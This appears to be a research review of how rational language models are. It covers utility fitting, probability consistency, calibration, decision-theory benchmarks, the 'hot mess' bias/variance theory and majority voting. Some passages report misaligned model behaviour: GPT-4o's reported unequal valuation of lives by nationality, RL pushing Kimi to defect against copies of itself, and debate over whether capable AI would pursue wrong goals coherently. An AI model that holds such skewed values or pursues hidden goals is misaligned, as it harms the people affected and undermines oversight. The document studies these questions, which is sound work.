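The argument also works without a dishonest trader. An agent might choose between the fruits by keeping a favourite and replacing it whenever it thinks of something better. With circular preferences, it would never stop replacing its favourite, so it would do better to treat all three fruits as equally good and eat one.

The argument that more capable models should be more rational has two parts. Training that rewards success on long tasks should weaken habits that waste money or time. A model with a more accurate picture of the world should also produce probabilities that are consistent with each other, because they all come from the same picture.

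### Why consistency may not follow

An agent can avoid exploitation without a complete set of preferences. Suppose it has no preference between a boat and a car. If it were exactly indifferent, adding $100 to the car would make it prefer the car, but it may have no preference between the boat and the car with $100 either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions exclude such gaps. If the agent starts with the car and $100, a trader could try to profit by offering the boat for both, then the car alone for the boat. The agent can protect itself by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the boat. This requires remembering earlier trades, which a language model usually can't do from one conversation to the next.

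Another objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One could assign a value of 1 to the exact sequence of events that occurred and 0 to every other sequence. Even the agent that paid three dollars to get its apple back would then have maximised utility. The claim that capable models maximise utility therefore rules out no behaviour unless we specify what counts as an outcome and require the function to be fairly simple. A simple function is one that, once fitted to some of a model's choices, predicts the rest.

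Most importantly, the theorems show that inconsistent agents can be exploited, but they don't show that training produces consistent ones. Training can remove an inconsistency only if it lowers the model's score, and few training tasks include a trader who exploits circular preferences. Gigerenzer and his colleagues looked for people who had lost money through such preferences and found none, which suggests that people are under little pressure to be consistent either. Researchers therefore need to measure whether capable models are consistent.

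### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure this. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

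There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs that seemed close. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which represents how much the model's valuation varies between attempts. The predicted probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

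where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. The fit uses 1,000 numbers, two per outcome, and the researchers tested it on pairs that they had left out. This largely answers the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function, because a function made up afterwards wouldn't predict new choices.

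For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Over 20 repeats of the same comparison, GPT-4o chose its more frequent answer 90.3% of the time on average. The random program's figure was 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 random choices rarely split evenly.

The researchers then compared all these measures with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge.

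| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| How decisively a model chooses (a rough test of completeness) | 0.87 |
| How often three choices form a circle (on a log scale) | −0.79 |
| How well the fitted utilities predict left-out choices | 0.76 |
| Gap between a gamble's utility and the average utility of its outcomes | −0.87 |
| How often the answer to an open question is the option with the highest fitted utility | 0.87 |

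If a model chose at random between each pair of three options, its choices would form a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Mazeika and colleagues report that the rate of circular choices fell below 1% for the largest models, although their figure for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%. The row on gambles is a direct test of expected utility. If a model's choices give $100 a utility of 1 and receiving nothing a utility of −1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.

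The correlations are strong, but part of the trend may have little to do with values. The sample ranges from models with about half a billion parameters, which can barely follow a question, to GPT-4o. A model has to understand both options before it can rank them consistently, so some of the improvement among the smaller models is probably just better comprehension. The sample also includes no models from after 2024, but *Do LLMs Have Desires?* has since repeated the procedure on a range of recent models and again found coherent preferences.

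These results seem to conflict with Bini and colleagues' finding that larger models made less rational choices, but the studies tested different things. Mazeika and colleagues described each gamble in terms of what the model would end up with, whereas Bini and colleagues described the same final amounts once as gains and once as losses. A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently and still choose differently when an outcome is described differently.

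One result in *Utility Engineering* suggests that a kind of inconsistency grows with capability. When models chose between $1,000 now and various amounts later, the choices of more capable models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of $t$ months divides the value of a sum by $1 + kt$. People discount in much the same way, and it can make them change their minds simply because time has passed. With $k = 0.2$, $1,000 now is worth more than $1,150 in a month, which is worth only $958. But if both payments are a year further off, they are worth $294 and $319, so an agent that discounts this way plans to wait for the larger sum. When the year is up, it takes the smaller one instead. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the discounting pattern as a sign that models care about the distant future, and they didn't test whether the models reverse their choices in this way.

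### What forced choices and wording can create

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't answer that it has no preference. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o chose "A" whichever option came first. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always choosing "A" indicates indifference, and they average the results from the two orders so that such pairs count as 50–50. The fitted utilities then predict choices much better.

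That improvement is weaker evidence than they suggest. A simple bias towards the letter A would affect mostly close decisions, and averaging would improve the fit in the same way. Three amounts of money are also too few to distinguish indifference from a gap in the model's preferences. A model that is indifferent at $3,000 should take the money at $3,500 and the car at $2,500. If it still answered "A" at both amounts, its preferences would be incomplete, like those of the agent with the boat.

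The prompt's wording is a separate problem, because a model asked which "state of the world" it would prefer could take this to mean which news would be more welcome. It is unsurprising that one more person somewhere has recovered from an illness, but an unexpected gift of $30 is a surprise, so a model could pick the $30 without valuing it above a life. This matters for the paper's claim that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When a critic ran similar comparisons in which each option described what happened to both groups, GPT-4o's apparent preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker.

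Mazeika and colleagues tested for effects of wording. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and new labels for the options. They also stayed highly correlated when the question came after a long programming task. But when outcomes range from an asteroid impact to a coffee mug, their utilities will correlate strongly under almost any wording that a model understands. The overall ranking can be stable while the exchange rate between two similar outcomes changes a lot, and the evidence supports the ranking much better than the exchange rates.

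In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which these values conflicted, and checked whether each model ranked the values the same way both times. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, they gave one of those answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

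The correlation between capability and how well the two rankings agreed depended on which answers the researchers allowed. They measured capability by score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was available for 16 of the models.

| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation with capability | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | −0.20 | .47 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | 0.58 | .02 |
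| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | −0.04 | .88 |

Only the middle of the three versions gave a significant result, and after a correction for three tests its p-value would be about .06. That is weak evidence that more capable models act more consistently on their values, though someone who ran only that version would conclude that they do. There is a reasonable argument for that version, since leaving out comparisons on which a model has no firm view should give a cleaner ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, leaving them out raised the agreement between the rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

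The many neutral answers aren't a failure of rationality either, because whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the case. A model that answers neutrally may be more sensible than one that always picks a side. It is harder to excuse that when the researchers put a model's own ranking into its instructions, its choices in the dilemmas often moved further from that ranking. This happened consistently with Claude models.

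### Do the probabilities add up?

Choices reveal little about the beliefs behind them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) points out that many different beliefs can lead to the same action. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever they think the chance of rain is above 30% will carry one whether they think it is 40% or 90%. To find out whether a model's beliefs are consistent, researchers have to ask it for probabilities.

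*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) tests whether models are consistent, using a dataset called ACCoRD. For example, the researchers ask one copy of a model for the probability of A and another copy for the probability of A and B together, then check that the second isn't higher. Because the copies can't see each other's answers, a model can't pass by noticing that the two questions are related. Other questions ask for a ranking of preferences. A model wrote nearly 14,000 such checks of 18 kinds, mostly about philosophy and other subjects in which experiments can't settle the answer. The researchers approved 567 of them by hand for the index.

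In August 2026 the best models were still well below perfect consistency. The highest score on the full index was 73.6, for Claude Opus 5, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, but this doesn't prove that models' probabilities have become more consistent, because ACCoRD makes up only 20% of the index and the rest measures different skills. The most capable model also didn't always score highest. Claude Fable 5 did better than Opus 5 on many outside benchmarks but worse on this index, even though the researchers used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused to reply.

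Some violations could come from random variation. Suppose a model's answers average 30% for A and 28% for "A and B", each with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single pair of answers would then rate "A and B" as more likely than A 39% of the time, even though the averages are consistent. A model that gives 50% to everything would pass many of the checks, failing only on questions with three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, where its probabilities add up to 150% or more.

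Consistency checks are particularly useful for forecasts because they can reveal errors before the outcome is known. For example, a model that gives a 40% chance of a recession by the end of 2027 and a 35% chance of one by the end of 2028 has made a mistake, because the second period includes the first.

### Calibration

Consistent probabilities can still be badly calibrated. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, for example, it rains on about 90% of the days given a 90% chance of rain. Good calibration doesn't take much skill, because a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated in a place where it rains on half of all days.

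There is a good theoretical reason to expect calibration from a model trained to predict text. If "yes" follows a certain question 70% of the time and the model gives it probability $p$, the average penalty is

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p = 0.7$. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has a different effect. The expected reward is $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$, which is largest when $p = 1$, so the model learns to say "yes" every time. The method that has done most to improve models at mathematics and programming can therefore make their token probabilities overconfident. The model might still be able to state its confidence accurately in words, but this kind of reward gives it no reason to.

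The evidence on weaker and stronger models depends heavily on the measure, since Ren and colleagues' two measures of calibration had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy. A likely reason for the difference is that some measures also reward getting the answer right. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. One that is right 95% of the time and always says 85% is off by ten points but scores

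$$0.95 \times 0.15^2 + 0.05 \times 0.85^2 \approx 0.06.$$

The second model scores much better on this measure, even though its confidence is further from its accuracy. The correlation of 0.20 is therefore more relevant, and it is weak enough that chance could explain it in a sample of a few dozen models. More capable models are right more often, but these data provide little evidence that their confidence matches their accuracy much better.

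### Applying Bayes' rule and condemning it

A person can also reason correctly and then object when somebody else reasons the same way. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for this, following earlier research on people. In their test, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimates which is which, learns that one of them has performed surgery, and estimates again. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses perform surgery.

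Suppose someone starts with a 70% chance that the man is the doctor, and thinks that 20% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery. If the man operated, the probability that he is the doctor is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.7}{0.20 \times 0.7 + 0.01 \times 0.3} \approx 0.98.$$

If the woman operated, swapping 0.3 and 0.7 in the same calculation gives 0.90. The surgery matters far more than the surgeon's sex, but under Bayes' rule the surgeon's sex still makes a small difference.

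Both models came close to the correct answers, as people do. But when asked to evaluate someone else who had used Bayes' rule in this way, they condemned that person more strongly than people had. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models share a human hypocrisy, judging other people by a different standard from the one they follow when solving a problem themselves.

This may be less inconsistent than it looks. In at least 99% of trials, the models gave exactly 0% as the share of nurses who perform surgery. If that is right, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, and the probability is 100% for both the man and the woman. By those figures, a person who still thought the man more likely to be the doctor after each had operated would be wrong. One can also believe a statement is accurate and still think less of someone for saying it. That could justify a low rating for morality,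 but hardly one for competence.

The models' answers to the reasoning task show a clearer inconsistency. When Claude first had to estimate how many nurses perform surgery, all 210 of its final answers to the problem were 100%, as its estimates required. When the nurse question came last, its median answer to the problem was 95%, which contradicts the 0% it then gave for nurses. Question order had a similar effect on GPT-4o and a smaller one on people. The study tested only two models, both far behind the current leaders, so it can't show whether greater capability reduces or increases this inconsistency.

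### When experts disagree about the right answer

All the tests so far rely on rules that most experts accept, at least as an ideal. Newcomb's problem is different. A player can take a closed box, or the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that one, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. Causal decision theory recommends both boxes, since the choice can't change what is already inside and the open box adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends the closed box, because people who take only that one nearly always become rich. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, the average winnings, given each choice, are

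$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p, \qquad \text{both: } 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.99$, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Philosophers still disagree about which to choose. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2020 survey in which about 39% of professional philosophers would take both boxes, the most common answer.

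Oesterheld and colleagues built DTBench, a dataset of questions about problems like this one. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have a correct answer, such as what a given theory recommends, and another 130 ask which choice the model itself favours. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models that scored higher on the first kind of question were more likely to favour one-boxing (taking only the closed box), as were models that scored higher on general benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 now answers 98% of the first kind correctly, according to Cooper and colleagues.

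This does not show that one-boxing is correct. The ability that makes a model good at questions with known answers might also lead it to the right answer here, but the models may instead have picked up the preference from their training text, which includes a good deal of writing by people who favour one-boxing. The correlation between decision-theory scores and opposition to causal decision theory is about 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only about 0.55 among OpenAI's, which suggests that something in each company's training also matters.

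*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports an experiment that changed the preference through training. The model Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each and two who defect get 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. The training compared each attempt with the others in its group. If a share $c$ of the group cooperates, then an attempt earns on average

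$$\text{cooperate: } c - (1-c) = 2c - 1, \qquad \text{defect: } 2c.$$

Defecting always earns one point more, so training strengthened it. But the group's average score is $c$, which falls from 1 to 0 as cooperation disappears. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, even in abstract discussion. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential choice to the causal one and two moved the other way. Training for reward thus changed the model's views on a contested theory while making its copies jointly worse off. Zhou and colleagues' rationality benchmark assumes that defection is the rational move in a single round, even though models play against copies of themselves. A supporter of evidential decision theory would count cooperation as rational.

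Answers to the attitude questions can also reflect concerns other than decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will make an AI agent behave more in line with causal decision theory. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as favoring that theory, but someone could easily reject the theory and still think the assistant has no duty to warn her.

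Even without agreement on the right theory, researchers can check whether a model follows any theory consistently. The LessWrong post describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026, all of which took one box. The million dollars was then reduced to $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one box now yields about $991 on average and both boxes about $1,010, so someone who reasons from these averages should switch to taking both. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched, but Grok 4 calculated that both boxes were worth more and still took one. Its calculation therefore can't be the reason for its choice, though a player could defend taking one box on a principle other than expected winnings.

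Researchers can also test whether a model recognises good arguments about unsettled questions. In LMCA, which makes up most of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Epoch AI reports how closely their ratings match those of experts, and the best models are also well below the estimated ceiling on this test. On arguments that several experts rated, the experts agreed with each other much more than with the models. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model's score partly measures how closely it matches one person's judgement.

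## Are the remaining errors systematic or random?

According to the money-pump argument, agents should become more consistent as they become more capable. In a blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued for the opposite view, which he called the "hot mess theory": more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He pointed to people, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet but often sabotage their own plans. If he is right, very capable AI systems will fail mostly through erratic mistakes, not by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

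### A survey of experts

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell any of them his hypothesis.

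Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held separately for living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. But the raters agreed much less about coherence than about intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suspected they had interpreted the question in different ways, and described the survey as a pilot.

The survey question described coherence in several ways, including how well an entity's behaviour fits "a single fixed utility function" and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat fits a single utility function well because it does only one thing, while a person who competently manages a job, a family and a garden fits one badly. One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong discussion of the survey, gave the example of an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will never pull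 the lever, however dry it gets, but people may still call it more coherent than a rat because its behaviour is simpler to describe. Sohl-Dickstein had a similar worry that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of their actions.

The result for organisations could also come from how the list was made. An institution can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and few people would list one that is neither. The less clever institutions on the list will therefore tend to be the single-minded ones, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general.

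Other critics thought that coherence mattered less than power. People kill amoebas with bleach even though amoebas behave more coherently than people do. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes the same point about the US Congress, which ranked near the bottom for coherence but would be formidable if it could achieve almost anything it wanted. This is a good objection to taking comfort from the survey, but neither the objection nor eleven people's rankings can establish whether capable agents are less coherent.

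### Splitting error into bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his theory in statistical terms that researchers can measure. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), he and his co-authors, Hägele, Gema and colleagues, did so. Suppose a model answers the same question $n$ times, the correct answer is $t$, the answers are $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and their average is $\bar{y}$. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

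$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - t)^2 = \underbrace{(\bar{y} - t)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error. If the correct answer is 10, two attempts might give the following results.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
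|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 and 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 9.99 and 10.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

Error incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, not their size. The model in the last row is nearly perfect, but it has the same error incoherence as the one that answered 8 and 12. A broken program that always prints 12 has an error incoherence of 0.

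For multiple-choice questions, one version of the measure treats an answer as a list of zeros with a one at the chosen option. Suppose a model picks the right option with probability $p$ and otherwise always picks the same wrong one. Then

$$\text{bias}^2 = 2(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = 2p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}} = p.$$

On a question like this, error incoherence equals the model's accuracy. If the model improves from never being right to being right 70% of the time, its error incoherence rises from 0 to 0.7. Over a whole benchmark the two can differ, because questions that the model always gets right raise its accuracy but add nothing to bias or variance.

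### Reasoning length

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, all recent models at the time. The tests included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU, an academic exam; 500 SWE-Bench tasks, in which a model must fix real software; and safety questions, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers collected 30 answers per question, three with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance also included changes in the answer caused by different examples.

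On every task, error incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. The models were also less accurate on the questions that made them reason longest, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the half with longer reasoning had much higher error incoherence. On SWE-Bench, splitting by number of actions gave a similar result.

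This control removes differences between questions, but not all the other factors that vary with length. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one has more places to branch and can end at any of them. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. The correlation with length is solid, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes a model erratic.

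Another of the paper's results suggests that longer reasoning doesn't itself make errors more incoherent. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget through the models' settings, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Incoherence rose sharply only when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on that question, which may be a sign that it was stuck.

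### Model size

The effect of model size on error incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models had lower error incoherence on the easier groups but higher error incoherence on the hardest one, because there bias fell with size about as fast as elsewhere while variance fell much more slowly. For example, if bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance only from 0.2 to 0.1, total error drops by two thirds, but error incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.5, meaning that a larger share of the remaining error is random.

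Error incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models on the hardest MMLU questions, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* notes that Gemma 3's incoherence fell with size in the other four groups of questions and dismisses Qwen3's upward slopes as noise. Size seems to have had no consistent effect, whereas reasoning length was a much better predictor of incoherence.

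Variance's share of the error increased most clearly with model size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They let each model take 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the target, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

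This experiment is less relevant than it looks. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the same starting point always led to the same path. The variance therefore came from differences between starting points, not from repeated attempts. Also according to the critique, the smallest models missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, so their bias was not evidence that they were pursuing another goal.

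### What the criticisms changed

The critique's main complaint was about the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests muddled thinking. In the original paper it meant only that a model's errors varied. *Latent Coherence* (2026) shows how confusing the word can be. It tests whether a model's probabilities fit together by asking for them in three different wordings. A mismatch that changes with the wording counts as noise, and one that stays the same counts as incoherence. But a model whose mismatch stayed the same would have an error incoherence of 0 under the formula in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with a mismatch of zero as the target.

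In reply to the critique, one of the researchers said that the term had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI alignment. The team then revised the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*. The conference version said that the longer models reason, "the more incoherent they become", while the current version says this about the models' failures and uses the term "error-incoherence". The team also revised the blog post, which had claimed that "scale doesn't imply supercoherence". It now claims only that larger models' errors aren't reliably more coherent.

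The criticism of the conclusions still stands, because the revised abstract still predicts that future AI systems will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The researchers measured bias on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires with known target answers. A model could have very little bias on these and still pursue a bad goal in situations that they don't cover. This weakens the argument a defender could make that low bias is reassuring because a model whose errors differ from run to run isn't working steadily towards anything in particular. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't measure much about hidden or open-ended goals. They also make an exception to their prediction for badly specified training goals, which they think could come to dominate the errors of very capable models.

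### Averaging over repeated runs

The split matters for rationality because people can reduce random errors by asking again and averaging the answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias stayed the same. If a single answer has a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging ten answers reduces the total error from 0.4 to 0.13, but no number of answers can bring it below 0.1. Averaging also would not reduce the anchoring effect that Kraishan found.

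When answers can't be averaged, a majority vote can reduce random errors in a similar way. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points from voting on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so many of the errors there must have varied between attempts. But *Odds Law* (2026) proves that even with unlimited votes, the error rate falls only to the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on each of 80 questions and 30% of the time on each of another 20. A single attempt gets 62% right on average. With enough attempts, the majority is almost always right on the 80 questions and wrong on the other 20, so accuracy approaches 80%.

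Even before it reaches the ceiling, repetition can be worth less than the number of runs suggests. If $N$ attempts have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6. A million attempts would be worth 3.3. The paper also considers giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, in the hope of making the errors less alike, and concludes that this doesn't work.

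### Agreement on wrong answers

People often take agreement between a model's repeated answers as a sign that the answer is right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reasoning affects this signal by giving two sizes of Qwen3 each of 1,171 problems eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on the hardest part of GPQA.

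The two studies measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that longer reasoning makes errors more random. A model that gives the right answer 70% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 30% has an error incoherence of 0.7, even though its wrong answers always match. Althoubi also compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues mostly compared longer with shorter reasoning.

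Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. This left fewer problems on which a vote could go wrong, but the wrong answers to those problems agreed with each other more. These effects roughly cancelled out, so voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement on the competition problems, with or without reasoning.

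When a model's repeated runs agree on a wrong answer, much of the agreement seems to come from a stable preference for one wrong answer to each question. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it gave each wrong answer, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement seen when the vote was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition.

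Systematic errors are hard to notice because the model tends to give the same wrong answer when asked again, which makes the answer look right. Althoubi cites an audit in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed, although the audit didn't record which version of the model each run used. He also cites a study by Tan and colleagues, which found that cases where all 15 attempts gave the same wrong answer did not become rarer as models grew. Larger models may make fewer mistakes overall, but this finding suggests that the mistakes majority voting can't fix are among the last to disappear.

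### Asking a different model

A second model could help if it makes different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The paper's inference that the models collectively know the answers is doubtful. It rests on at least one model being right for 98.4% of the questions, but if the questions have four options, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right $1 - 0.75^{15} \approx 98.7\%$ of the time.

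Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety helps less than one might hope. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong in 8.8% of cases. Replacing one with a less similar model that reduces the correlation to 0.2 lowers this only to 7.2%, whereas halving both error rates lowers it to 3.7%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell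 only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, shared errors rose slightly. They also cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If two models each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" when asked about each claim separately, both models must have made a mistake. But if both accept only the second claim, they are consistent and wrong, and checking for contradictions cannot detect the error.

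### Varying the question as well as the run

Whether an error looks systematic or random also depends on what the researcher varies. Bini and colleagues tested models on two identical gambles. Three of the large models answered each question the same way every time, so repeating only one question would not have revealed that their answers to the two were inconsistent.

Averaging over different wordings of a prompt can cancel some biases that remain after averaging over repeated runs of the same prompt. If one wording mentions a high number and another a low one, the two anchoring effects may partly offset each other. But this works only if the user already suspects that the number matters, and it doesn't help with an error that every wording produces. Averaging is also much harder when a model takes actions. A user can ask for a budget estimate ten times and take the average, but an agent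 that has deleted a file or sent an email usually can't go back and try again.

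## Where do the errors come from, and can they be removed?

Averaging repeated answers can't remove an error that a model makes every time, so a lasting fix has to address the cause. The main suspected causes are the human text that models first learn to predict, the later training on instructions and feedback, and the conversation before a question.

### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

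A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning) and often on human feedback. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions on three human biases.

In the decoy effect, adding a phone that is clearly worse than one of two others makes people more likely to choose the phone that beats it. In belief bias, people accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is plausible. For example, they may agree that some diamonds are transparent because all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent. The certainty effect is a relative of Allais's example. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but would rather have a certain $3,000 than an 80% chance of $4,000. If $u(0) = 0$, multiplying both sides by four gives

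$$0.20\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000) \iff 0.80\,u(4000) > u(3000),$$

so expected utility requires the same preference in both questions.

The table gives bias scores before and after tuning, on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the bias runs in the same direction as the human one. The belief scores show how much more often a model judged an argument correctly when the conclusion's plausibility suggested the right answer.

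| Test | GPT-3 DaVinci → Davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favours the dearer product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy favours the cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
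| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

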